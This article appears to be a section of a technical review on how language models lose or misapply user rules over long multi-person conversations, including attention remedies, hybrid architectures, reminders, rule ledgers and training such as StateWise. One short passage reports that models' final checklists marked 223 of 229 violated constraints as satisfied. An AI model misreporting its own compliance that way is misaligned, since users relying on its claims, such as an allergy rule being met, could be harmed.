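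The length of the history isn't the main obstacle. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full six months of history. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, which suggests that the models had often failed to infer the change from the conversations alone.

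It isn't always obvious that a model should infer a changed preference from an event the user mentions. When three human annotators were given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases, so most of the changes can be inferred, at least by someone who knows to look for one. But Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often events in their lives changed related preferences, and only 17.5% of the events changed several of them substantially. An assistant that keeps to a user's stated preference after the user has only mentioned some news will therefore often be right. It should also ask before dropping a food restriction, because wrongly keeping Ben's rule would only mean he goes without ham, while wrongly assuming Ana's allergy has gone could put her in hospital.

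### Too little weight or too much

Zhu's results show that models can give too much weight to an old rule like Ben's, which was stated just as early as Ana's. So the failures in long conversations don't all come from models giving early statements too little weight.

Age alone doesn't predict which outdated value a model will return either. Guo and colleagues found that models most often returned one of the latest outdated values. In one test, all seven of GPT-4o's errors were one of the two most recent. They note that another 2026 study, by Chattaraj and Raj, used a different procedure and found that models returned the earliest values most often.

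The results make more sense if a statement's influence depends largely on how closely it matches what the model is writing and whether it has been repeated since, and only partly on whether it still holds. Ana's rule has little influence when the user asks for "the menu", because nothing in the request relates to nuts. Ben's old rule has a strong influence when the model writes about his plate, because that is what the rule covers. In Dokme and Heck's matched dialogues, withdrawing a statement cut its effect by more than half, but in the smaller models the remaining effect was often enough to produce the wrong reply.

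This limits any remedy that only makes early text more influential. Increasing a model's attention to the opening messages might keep it from recommending the almond tart to Ana, but those messages also contain Ben's old rule, and nothing in its wording shows that it is out of date.

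## Do changes to attention or architecture help?

Raising a trained model's attention to its opening instruction makes it follow the instruction for longer, but somewhat weakens its other abilities. The tests so far have used small or old models, and rules that apply to the whole reply, such as which language to use. New designs that require their own training are often better at finding facts in long texts. There is very little evidence on whether they follow rules in a conversation, and apparently none on rules that belong to several people.

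### Adding attention while the model runs

Li, Liu and colleagues, who linked drift in chatbots to fading attention, also designed a remedy that needs no training, called split-softmax. For each attention head, it adds up the weights on the system message to get their total share, π, and replaces that share with:

π′ = πᵏ

The method raises the system message's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is a setting between 0 and 1, and 1 leaves the share unchanged. It multiplies each weight on the system message by πᵏ/π and every other weight by (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π), so the weights still add up to 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The share still falls as the conversation grows, but at this setting a tenfold drop becomes roughly threefold.

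The researchers tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B in eight-round conversations, with five system messages in 20 combinations. They compared it with repeating the system message before the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With all three methods, stronger settings made the model follow the system message better but lowered its MMLU score. For the same drop in MMLU score, the model followed the system message at least as well on average with split-softmax as with the other two methods.

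That average doesn't show a difference that matters in long conversations. When all three methods lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount, split-softmax did better in the early rounds, but repeating the system message did better in the later ones.

Xiang instead uses a weaker form of the boost described earlier. It adds s × ln(n/P) to the prompt's attention scores, where n is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s sets the strength. For a 20-token rule in a 10,000-token conversation, a strength of 0.5 adds 3.1 to each of the rule's scores, which multiplies by 22 the rule's weight relative to the other text. At this strength, perplexity in Pythia-160m rose by only 2.6%.

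Xiang then told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The boost raised the share of replies wholly in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5B version of the model, the share was already 84% without the boost and reached 94% to 100% with it. A constant boost of the same average size worked as well as one that grew with length.

The boost also made the larger model write about the instruction itself. It did so in the second half of the text in 19% of cases without the boost and in 56% to 69% with it. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

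A more natural test used eight turns, in which the user asked in English for one chapter of a story after another. Xiang ran 32 conversations with the 1.5B model in each condition:

| Boost | French share of the last replies | Conversations wholly in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% | 78% |
| Growing with length, weaker | 90% | 84% |
| Growing with length, stronger | 96% | 91% |
| Constant, weaker | 94% | 84% |
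| Constant, stronger | 94% | 88% |

The difference between 78% and 91% is only four conversations, so Xiang calls these results trends. The extra talk about the instruction appeared mostly in the first reply, and replies became about 10% shorter.

These experiments test a lasting rule in a dialogue, but the rule is easy to follow because French replies reinforce it. Ana's nut rule has no comparable reinforcement. The software must also know which words to boost, which is easier for a system message in a fixed place than for a rule somewhere in the user's messages, perhaps in the same sentence as Ben's outdated one.

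One solution is to let the user mark the important words. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) adjust attention as the model writes so that the marked text gets at least a chosen share. A guaranteed minimum would stop dilution of that text altogether. The method improved results on tasks with several instructions, in models of different sizes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simpler variants. PASTA reduces attention to everything else in selected heads, and InstABoost adds a constant to the instruction's scores in all heads. Xiang's results suggest that a constant may be enough. However, the user would have to remember to mark Ana's rule before asking for the menu, and repeating the rule would be just as easy.

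### Storing instructions apart from the conversation

*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes what the model reads instead of its attention weights, although the method's full name is "role-aware heuristic episodic attention". The paper originally attributed the loss of instructions to standard attention giving every token equal weight, which standard attention doesn't do. The October 2026 revision, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops this claim and shortens the method's name to REA.

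A small classifier first decides whether a user's message contains a lasting instruction. If so, the system adds the message to a list at the start of the context for every later reply. The system also compresses each of the model's replies into eight vectors. It compares each new message with these vectors, then includes the most similar exchanges in full and moderately similar ones with the reply compressed, and leaves out the rest. The model can read the compressed replies only after training on 40,000 conversations, which adjusts small add-on modules and leaves the original weights unchanged.

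On a test of lasting instructions in conversations of 5 to 12 turns, Mistral-7B scored 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with REA. The score fell to 1.95 when REA kept its similarity search but not its instruction list. An instruction to begin every answer with the letter "o" has nothing in common with a question about sport, so a similarity search leaves it out.

However, much of the improvement seems to come from hiding the model's own earlier replies, so the list may not be the main reason for it. With the list, the score was 6.63 with all of those replies included and 7.89 with none. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models build on their early mistakes.

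REA might not help with the dinner. Its classifier is meant to detect instructions that affect all later replies, such as rules about style, length or language, and "Ana can't eat nuts" may not look like one. If the classifier misses the rule, the system tries to retrieve it by comparing the new request with the assistant's old replies, not with the user's words. The published procedure also only adds to the list, so after Ben changed his mind, the old pork rule would stay at the top of the context, at best with the correction below it.

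In a separate test, the classifier found 89% of the lasting instructions, and 62% of the messages it flagged contained one. Hong and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

### Redesigning the attention formula

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) counters dilution by multiplying every attention score by s ln n before the softmax, where n is the number of tokens the head can read and s is a number that each head learns. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers grew almost exactly with ln n.

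Scalable-Softmax multiplies attention scores by s log n, where n is the context length and s is a learned parameter, so the gaps between scores widen as the context grows. A token whose original score exceeds all others by more than about 1/s keeps the head's attention at any length. If its lead is smaller, its share still shrinks, but more slowly than with ordinary softmax. Suppose a 20-token rule gets 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, with the same original scores, it would get 1.1% with ordinary softmax and 2.2% with Scalable-Softmax. Scalable-Softmax therefore helps most when the request closely matches the rule, which a request for the menu may not.

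Nakanishi tested the design on text prediction and on finding a fact, such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422", in unrelated text. The new model could find the number in contexts about ten times as long as those it had trained on, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. But Nakanishi had altered the position encoding of both models after training, which harmed the standard model even on short texts. Dilution may therefore not explain the whole gap. Models given the new formula only after training improved much less. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also found that Scalable-Softmax helped models retrieve a passkey from long texts with almost every position encoding tested.

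Differential attention is designed to reduce the influence of distracting text. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, which cancels out weight that both place on irrelevant tokens. *Differential Transformer* (2024) tested this on texts of about 4,000 tokens containing several similar facts, some of which the model had to report. As the number of facts grew, the standard transformer's accuracy dropped while the new design's held steady. The advantage was greatest when the facts were in the first half of the text. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) adapts the method to models that are already trained, and raised a 3B Llama model's accuracy on a similar task from 66.9% to 78.3%. Of the redesigned formulas, this one looks most promising for a dinner with many guests, because their diets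 are similar facts that compete for attention. However, the test only measures how well a model reports facts, with no rules to follow.

Gated attention, the subject of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), reduces the need for attention sinks by letting a learned gate shrink a head's output almost to zero. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) compares gating with sparse attention, in which each token reads only a selection of the earlier ones, and with a combination of the two. These are scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and tracking information in long texts:

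| Tokens | Standard | Sparse | Gated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 66.6 | 69.5 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 62.2 |

The large gains appear only at 64,000 tokens and above, where the researchers had extended the position encoding to cover longer texts. At about 10,000 tokens, the length of the dinner conversation, gating alone adds little more than a point. A design that prevents a collapse in very long contexts may therefore do little to stop a model from overlooking a rule in a shorter one.

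### Reading only part of the context

Sparse attention can increase the attention an early rule gets or eliminate it. If a head reads 2,000 of 10,000 tokens and scores them all equally, a 20-token rule among them gets 1% of the attention instead of 0.2%. If the selection leaves the rule out, the rule gets no attention from that head, however high its score would have been. Many methods select text by how well it matches the current token, so the head could skip a rule about nuts if the request doesn't mention them.

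Sparse attention, which skips some of the text, doesn't necessarily make tracking worse. *Flux Attention* (2026) applied a sparse method to Llama-3.1-8B and scored 2.59 points higher than full attention on two RULER tasks combined, one of which requires following the values of variables through a text.

A sliding window limits which tokens an attention head can attend to by distance alone. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a head can't attend to a rule 9,000 tokens back. The rule can still affect the reply if tokens in between carry information about it, or if other layers attend to the full context.

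*State Space Attention* (2026) shows that performance depends heavily on which text a model keeps. It compares models with about 400 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens. A transformer that could read only the latest 576 tokens averaged 14.6% on the RULER benchmark, while a model that could read the same number but scored earlier text to decide what to keep averaged 56.4%. Preventing the scoring part from learning hardly changed this result, so the gain doesn't depend on learning which text matters. A transformer trained to read all 8,000 tokens still did better.

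In another test, the models had to combine several linked facts. When the facts came at a random position in the text, no model did better than chance, including the transformer with full attention. Yet the selective model's memory held 97.1% of the relevant passages. Like a transformer, a new architecture has to be able to use a rule as well as retain it.

### A memory of fixed size

Recurrent layers don't keep earlier tokens at all. They update a memory of fixed size as they read, and later tokens can use only what that memory still holds. State-space layers work in a similar way. In Gated DeltaNet, a common recurrent design, the memory is a table of numbers S, and each token changes it as follows:

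Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The layer stores the content v under a label, the vector k. It erases a fraction β of what it already holds under that label, writes v there, and multiplies the older memory by α, a number between 0 and 1.

An early rule can therefore fade or be overwritten. If α were always 0.999, only 0.005% of the rule's original trace would remain after 10,000 tokens, though at 0.9999 it would be 37%. Space is also limited. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of 96 numbers, so a head can hold at most 96 labels that don't overlap, and writing under any further label disturbs existing content. The memory of one such layer is about 1 MiB at any length, compared with 128 MiB for a common form of full attention at 32,000 tokens. The layer therefore has to discard most details before the user has asked for the menu.

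*Retrievit* (2026) tested models with 150 to 160 million parameters and found that state-space models were worse than a transformer at retrieving information from their context, even with a larger memory. Adding a single transformer layer improved them. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that many large, efficient models also keep some full attention. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear are examples of these hybrids.

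The erasing step can help when facts change. If "Ben avoids pork" and "Ben eats pork" produce the same label and β is 1, storing the second removes the first. In this way, a recurrent layer could keep the running record that Tang and colleagues didn't find in CodeLlama.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can track variables that keep their first value, receive new values, increase by a set amount or swap values. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Recurrent and hybrid models were perfect or nearly perfect on everything except swaps. Transformers learned to track fixed and replaced values at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences, either immediately or at about ten times the training length, depending on their position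 encoding.

The advantage largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid counterpart both reached only about 90% on replaced values, and neither did better than chance on swaps at any length. An architecture that can keep a running record won't necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text.

### Two nearly matched models

Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B provide the best large comparison, because they share most of their training recipe. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use a sliding window, and Merrill and colleagues replaced these with recurrent layers. They also tried two ways of extending the hybrid to long texts, one that stretches the position encoding, as in Olmo 3, and one that removes it. The RULER scores were:

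| Tokens | Olmo 3 | Hybrid, encoding stretched | Hybrid, encoding removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but this combines the effects of the new layers and the change in position encoding. With the encoding stretched in both models, the gain is 6 points. The recurrent layers also replaced layers that attend only to a limited window of tokens. At 4,000 tokens, where that window covers nearly all of the input, Olmo 3 does better than the model with recurrent layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that recurrent layers preserve an early fact better than full attention in every layer would.

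Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, come closest to a test with several entities. They gave the same two models texts that assign different attributes to two entities, then asked which entity had a particular attribute. Filler put 32 to 1,024 tokens between the fact and the answer. The hybrid did better on this task and on choosing the right pronoun for a person mentioned earlier by role. Olmo 3 did better at closing brackets, and the hybrid's general lead in predicting text almost vanished when a phrase repeated an earlier one.

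So recurrent layers may help a model remember who is who, while attention helps it recover exact words. A model needs both abilities to follow Ana's rule. But the test involved only two entities and at most about a thousand tokens, and it ended with a direct question about the attribute.

### Untested on the dinner

No study appears to have compared any of these designs with a matched standard transformer on tasks where several people each have their own rules. The published tests of the trained designs described here measure retrieval, tracking and text prediction, and none covers even a single rule in dialogue. Many of the results come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Companies have trained far larger hybrids, but these have no matched standard versions, so the effect of their architecture can't be isolated.

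Some researchers expect new architectures to be necessary. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), constraints accumulate over ten turns. Qwen3-8B's accuracy falls from 72% to 6%, and that of the much larger gpt-oss-120b falls from 93% to 40%. The paper concludes that keeping track of constraints over many turns will probably require architectural support, but it doesn't test any architectural changes.

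The growing number of constraints could also explain most of the decline in its figures, even if no model loses track of early ones. If each turn adds one constraint and a model satisfies each independently at its first-turn rate, a model with a rate of 72% would satisfy all ten 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 93% would do so 48% of the time. Both results are close to the observed figures.

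The Olmo models would allow a direct test, because Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid the same chat training as Olmo 3. Researchers could take both models through the dinner conversation and ask for separate plates. If the recurrent layers replace outdated facts, the hybrid should serve Ben the ham more often than Olmo 3 does. If the recurrent layers' small memory loses early details and the remaining attention layers don't recover them, the hybrid should also put nuts on Ana's plate more often.

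## Do reminders, separate records or training help?

Reminders, separate records and training each reduce some failures, but not the same ones. A reminder mainly helps when a model has failed to retrieve a rule. A separate record can also supply whose rule it is, what it covers and its current version, provided the record is correct. Training small models on examples of relapse made them follow withdrawn rules less often, but also made them worse at following other instructions. Most of the tests used rules that apply to the whole reply, such as a word limit, so they provide little evidence about rules that belong to different people.

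### Repeating what the user said

Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of repetition in their test, which revealed each task piece by piece. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with each new one. In the other, the user repeated nothing until a final message, which told the model its answers had been wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again.

Both methods raised scores, but not to the level models reached when they received all the pieces in one message. The reported improvement from constant repetition was 15–20%. Warning the model at the start that the details would arrive in stages added only about 1%.

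The final recap contains the same list as the one-message control, so the model doesn't have to find anything in earlier turns. The main difference from the control is the preceding conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers. A reminder doesn't remove those answers from the context. In the dinner example, if the assistant had already proposed an almond tart, that proposal would still be there after a reminder of the nut rule.

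Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model gather all their requirements into one instruction, then use that instruction to start a new conversation. In the dinner example, this would also remove Ben's old rule, if the model left it out of the instruction.

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) automates something similar. It condenses the history in the background while the user chats, and is meant to keep only the essential information. This cut the text by up to 72% in ten-turn dialogues, while accuracy across 13 models improved or held steady. But condensing can also cause the storage failure described at the start, in which "no nuts" is kept but Ana's name is lost.

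### Reminding the model of a rule

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* tests reminders on more than 8,000 prompts with no earlier conversation. In each, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B had to write something in a given format, such as an article in capital letters. The models broke the format more often when the prompt also contained a second task, such as a trivia question or a maths problem. The paper reports losses of 2 to 21%, though its main results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 points.

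Another version of the prompt put the rule at the top, under a heading that marked it as important, and ended with an instruction to follow all the formatting instructions. Models then followed the rule 90% to 100% of the time.

The reminder doesn't explain all of the improvement, because this version also dropped the original writing task, so the model had to answer the trivia question in capitals but no longer had to write the article. In 169 of 187 failures that the study sorted by hand, the model had followed the rule in one part of its reply and broken it in another, which is much less likely when there is only one task. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to put its whole response in quotation marks, but it put a speech inside them and then answered a trivia question outside them. This is a scope error, because the model applied a rule for the whole reply to only one part of it.

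A second experiment tested the closing reminder by comparing pairs of prompts with and without it. The prompts contained one to five formatting rules and up to three maths problems. The reminder raised the share of replies that met every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The share fell for some combinations of rules and problems, but with only ten prompts for each combination, chance could explain that. The reminder told models to follow the rules but didn't restate them, which may be why it helped so little.

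Zhu and Yuan tested reminders that repeat the rule itself. Their method, Structured State Anchoring, places the active rule before each turn and rewords it as a condition that is easy to check. It then checks the reply and, if the reply fails, asks for another, up to twice. The table shows how often replies at turn 12 both followed the rule and answered the request:

| Model | No reminder | Plain reminder | Structured State Anchoring |
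|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

Gemini gained 24.4 points, and a plain reminder achieved about half that gain. Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the method's benefit to placing the rule before each turn, 14% to the rewording, and 24% to checking and retrying. Placing the rule there increased the token count by about 13%, and the full method about doubled Gemini's response time.

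The check can catch errors where the model retrieved a rule but didn't apply it. A reminder alone often can't fix these errors. When Zhu and Yuan reminded models of the rule after a failure, 30 of 79 cases did not fully recover. However, the checker must be able to recognize a violation. A simple program can count bullet points, but checking Ana's plate requires knowing that marzipan contains almonds.

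### Reminders against a competing request

Reminders are less reliable when the user keeps asking for something that works against the rule. Kruthof added checkpoints to the pressure condition, which made the model review the research brief after the second and fourth turns. With the checkpoints, Qwen3-235B's "knows but violates" rate was 36.0% instead of 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 86.8% instead of 98.7%. The rate barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stricter judge scored Sonnet, so the changes within each model are more meaningful than the differences between models.

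Sonnet may have benefited more than these figures indicate, because a length limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete proposals, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20.

Pointing out specific mistakes didn't reliably help either. After each of the first five turns in a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini listed the constraints that a proposal had broken. Of the four models Kruthof compared, only Flash-Lite clearly improved, by about 26 points.

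The models' own checks failed to catch broken constraints. The final checklists of five commercial models included 229 constraints that a judge had found stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of them as satisfied and flagged none as broken. So when an assistant ends its menu with "nut-free for Ana", the user still has good reason to check the ingredients.

### A correct list of the rules

Zhu's ReBIND is meant to stop models from following withdrawn rules. Software outside the model records each rule change and adds a list of the current rules to every request. With such a list, Qwen3-8B stopped going back to withdrawn rules. According to Varshney and Yadav, the method costs about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary reply and works only for code.

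Varshney and Yadav tried the same idea on Llama 3.1 8B with formatting rules. They call their ledgers oracles because a program that knew every change in the script compiled them, so they were always right. These are the results for 300 conversations:

| What the model received | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| Also a list of the rules in force | 0.877 | 0.148 |
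| Also a list of the rules in force and the withdrawn rules, marked "do not follow" | 0.871 | 0.380 |

Listing the rules in force helped Varshney and Yadav's model follow them but didn't make it return to old rules less often. This differs from Zhu's result, possibly because their model had often already written replies that followed the old rule, and adding a list leaves those replies in the context.

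Listing the withdrawn rules nearly tripled relapse, even under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. With a small model, recording that Ben has no dietary restrictions is therefore safer than recording that his pork rule no longer applies.

### Correcting the action directly

Dokme and Heck built a controller that edits the model's database search without changing the conversation. Just before the model writes the search, a probe reads its hidden states and estimates which types of constraint are active. If the search omits a type that the probe identified as active, such as price range, the controller adds it, using the value from the user's latest explicit statement. The controller can also remove a constraint, unless the user's words still support it.

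They compared the controller with two ways of writing out all the current constraints before each search, one using the model itself and the other a small, separately trained model. The figures are averages over five models, each with 1,000 simulated users:

| Method | Searches exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct searches left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | – |
| Model writes out the constraints, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
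| Separately trained model writes them out | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% |
| Correct search supplied | 98.3% | 42.3% | – |

Writing out the whole state corrected some searches but introduced errors into many that were already right. The controller avoided most of these errors by making only selected edits, and it added 5 to 7 milliseconds per search in the two models where Dokme and Heck timed it. Even when the researchers supplied the correct search, fewer than half the tasks succeeded, which means many of the failures came from later steps.

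The controller is best at correcting failures to apply a rule. It restored 83% of the omissions in which the measurements had shown nothing wrong, but only 13% of those in which the model favoured a wrong value. It also keeps whichever service the model selected to search, so it can't move a constraint from the hotel to the restaurant. Handling a menu would be harder, because the method relies on fixed fields and a list of known values. It also needs access to the model's hidden states.

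### Who should keep the record?

Models read individual changes well but are bad at keeping track of them. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, show this with access logs in which services gain, lose and regain permission to use resources. At the end, the model must decide whether a particular service may act.

Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events when it read the whole log, but 48% after 256, which is no better than guessing. When it was given only the current state, it could still separate permitted requests from forbidden ones at every length. Stronger models can handle longer logs without a separate record. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, scored only 4 points higher with the state than with the log at 256 events, and about 10 points higher at 1,024. A strong model probably doesn't need a separate record just to work out three rules for a dinner.

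When Qwen2.5-14B kept the record itself, rewriting it every 16 events, its accuracy fell to chance after 256 events. Only 8 of 80 final records still mentioned the service and resource in question, even though the model hadn't run out of space. It had left out entries that seemed inactive and never restored them. Ana's rule could disappear in the same way during thirty messages about trains and a leaking tap.

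Yet the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it read them one at a time. The best arrangement was for the model to read each change and ordinary code to update the record, which gave 80% accuracy after 256 events. Accuracy was 59% when the model also updated the record.

When Guo and Guo also showed models the full log alongside the correct state, the models' answers moved back toward those they gave from the log alone. The same may happen in a chat application that adds a record but keeps the whole conversation.

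### Records for several people

Guo and Guo varied the number of events about other services and resources separately from the length of the log. Increasing either made the models less accurate, while further updates to the permission in question made little difference. In another test, a strongly worded withdrawal of one service's permission led a 7B model to refuse a different service that had valid permission. These tests are close to the missing experiment on group size and length, but they concern access decisions, not constraints on a reply. They also vary the number of events about other entities, not the number of entities.

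Zheng and colleagues' system, SpeakerMem-R1, deals more directly with people. It stores every message word for word with its speaker, and a language model writes a second set of records based on those messages. Each record shows who provided the information, whom it concerns, and whether it belongs to one person or the group. An update links to the older version instead of overwriting it. If Chloe said she loves nuts, the system should add this under Chloe and leave Ana's restriction unchanged.

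The records offer no clear advantage when a chat is short enough for the model to read in full. On SocialMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well with the records as with the whole chat, while GPT-5.6-luna scored 64.4% with the records, about 7 points lower than with the whole chat. The records did better than other memory systems, the best of which reached 56.8% with DeepSeek and 61.3% with GPT-5.6-luna.

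For chats that don't fit in the context, the results depended on the model. On GroupMemBench, the system beat a keyword search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.9% to 44.6%) but lost to it with GPT-5.6-luna (42.7% to 46.2%). Removing either the personal or the group records lowered accuracy on all three group-chat benchmarks in the study, so both kinds seem useful.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model to write the records. Part of its reward depended on the person whose records were least accurate, so good records of a talkative guest couldn't make up for poor records of a quiet one. Training raised accuracy on 305 questions from 57.4% to 68.2%, close to the 71.5% achieved with a large model's records.

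Of these remedies, only the group-chat memory systems and Guo and Guo's access records have been tested with many entities that each have their own facts. The group-chat tests use direct questions, so they measure whether a system can find Ana's restriction but not whether it leaves nuts out of her meals. SpeakerMem-R1 also requires information about who is in the group and who wrote each message.

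### When the record is wrong

An outdated record can be worse than no record. Zhu and Yuan tested this in 35 conversations in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule. Models that saw only the conversation followed the old rule once. When a reminder still listed the old rule as active, they followed it in 26 of the 35 conversations (74.3%). In one case, the user had changed the required last word from END to DONE, and the model went back to END. With a corrected reminder, no reply followed the old rule.

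In these tests, the models handled the change well until the record contradicted it. An application that did not update Ben's entry could therefore cause the model to go back to the old information, a mistake it would have avoided without the record.

None of these studies tested a record that listed a correct rule under the wrong person's name. If the application stored the nut rule under Chloe, each reminder would repeat the mistake, and a model that followed its instructions more closely would probably make the wrong plate more often. Showing the record to the user would help, because a wrong name is easier to spot in a short list than in forty messages.

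### A reminder for the dinner

The following reminder is an illustration, which nobody has tested. The user or the application would send it together with the request for the menu:

| Holder | Rule | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No nuts | Everything Ana eats, including shared dishes | In force |
| Ben | No dietary restrictions | Ben's food | Current |
| Whole group | Spend no more than 60 euros | The total for all three guests | In force |

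The request would also ask for a separate plate for each guest, with the ingredients.

Placing Ana's rule next to the request should make it easier to retrieve. Including her name makes the model less likely to attribute the rule to Chloe, and stating the budget's scope rules out reading it as 60 euros each. Ben's row gives his current status without mentioning pork because of what happened when Varshney and Yadav listed withdrawn rules. The ingredients let the user or a second model check whether the assistant has applied Ana's rule.

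### Teaching a model to let go of a rule

A model wouldn't need an external ledger if it could keep an accurate record itself. But when Varshney and Yadav asked Llama 3.1 8B to keep one, as described earlier, its answers got worse. Its lists left out rules, confused one kind of rule with another, turned details of the task into rules and never included a withdrawn rule. Relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162, and the share of conversations with no broken rules or relapses fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

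The training method StateWise uses scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. Because a program writes the scripts, it can check each reply against the rules in force at that turn without a human or another model.

In the first two stages, which are supervised training, the model imitates good examples to learn how to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and how to answer when given the correct list. The model then writes both the list and the reply for new conversations. The researchers keep a turn for further training only if the list is exactly right and the reply follows every active rule and no withdrawn one.

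The third stage is preference training. The model sees pairs of replies to the same conversation, and the training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In most pairs, the worse reply follows a withdrawn rule. This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on two graphics processors. The results come from the same 300 conversations as the ledger tests:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Persistence | Relapse | Conversations without an error |
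|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.799 | 0.130 | 29.0% |
| After supervised training | 0.853 | 0.246 | 32.7% |
| After preference training | 0.834 | 0.094 | 37.0% |

Supervised training made the model better at following active rules but nearly doubled relapse. The filter had removed every relapse from the examples, so the training never showed the model that relapse was wrong. Even training on single prompts with no withdrawals raised relapse, to 0.164. A model that gets better at obeying rules apparently also becomes more likely to keep obeying ones the user has withdrawn.

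Preference training reversed this increase but hardly changed the accuracy of the lists, so the model had become better at acting on them. The 92% figure for familiar rules overstates how accurate the lists were in these 300 conversations, which included six kinds of rule that the model had not trained on. Only about half of the lists were exactly right.

Two control experiments show that the content of the pairs mattered. Relapse stayed at 0.242 when the researchers swapped the labels in half of the pairs, and rose to 0.284 when every pair concerned an active rule.

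Preference training led to clearly less relapse than supervised training in every test. The improvement over the original model is less certain. It was clear in the main Llama run and in Qwen2.5-7B, where relapse fell from 0.230 to 0.144. In a second Llama run, relapse fell only from 0.124 to 0.097, which could be chance, and the result for reworded instructions was borderline.

The trained models also relapsed less than untrained ones that had a correct list of the rules in force. The two approaches were closer in the share of conversations without an error. For Llama, the shares were about the same, at 39.0% for the untrained model with the correct list and 37.0% for the trained model. With reworded instructions, the list did better, by 40.3% to 34.0%. With Qwen, training did better, by 35.7% to 26.0%.

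All the rules in these tests were about format and applied to the whole reply, so the training can't have taught the model to keep one guest's rule apart from another's. Relapse scores also left out rules against using a certain word, because untrained models satisfied them about 95% of the time by chance. The results therefore don't show whether StateWise would help with a withdrawn prohibition such as Ben's.

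The training also made Llama worse at following other instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of single prompts, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. Its score on the third turn of Multi-IF, where rules accumulate and the user never withdraws one, fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models raised these scores to 70.6% and 40.7%, and the share of conversations without an error to 41.3%. But relapse also rose, to 0.152, slightly above its level before training.

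## Do larger and newer models fail less?

Larger and newer models usually fail less. The improvement is large when a model must choose between an old and a new version of a rule, and much smaller for some other failures. People who describe this progress also tend to mix up a model's size, its release date and whether it reasons in writing before it answers. This year's chatbot may differ from last year's in all three, so comparing them doesn't show which change helped.

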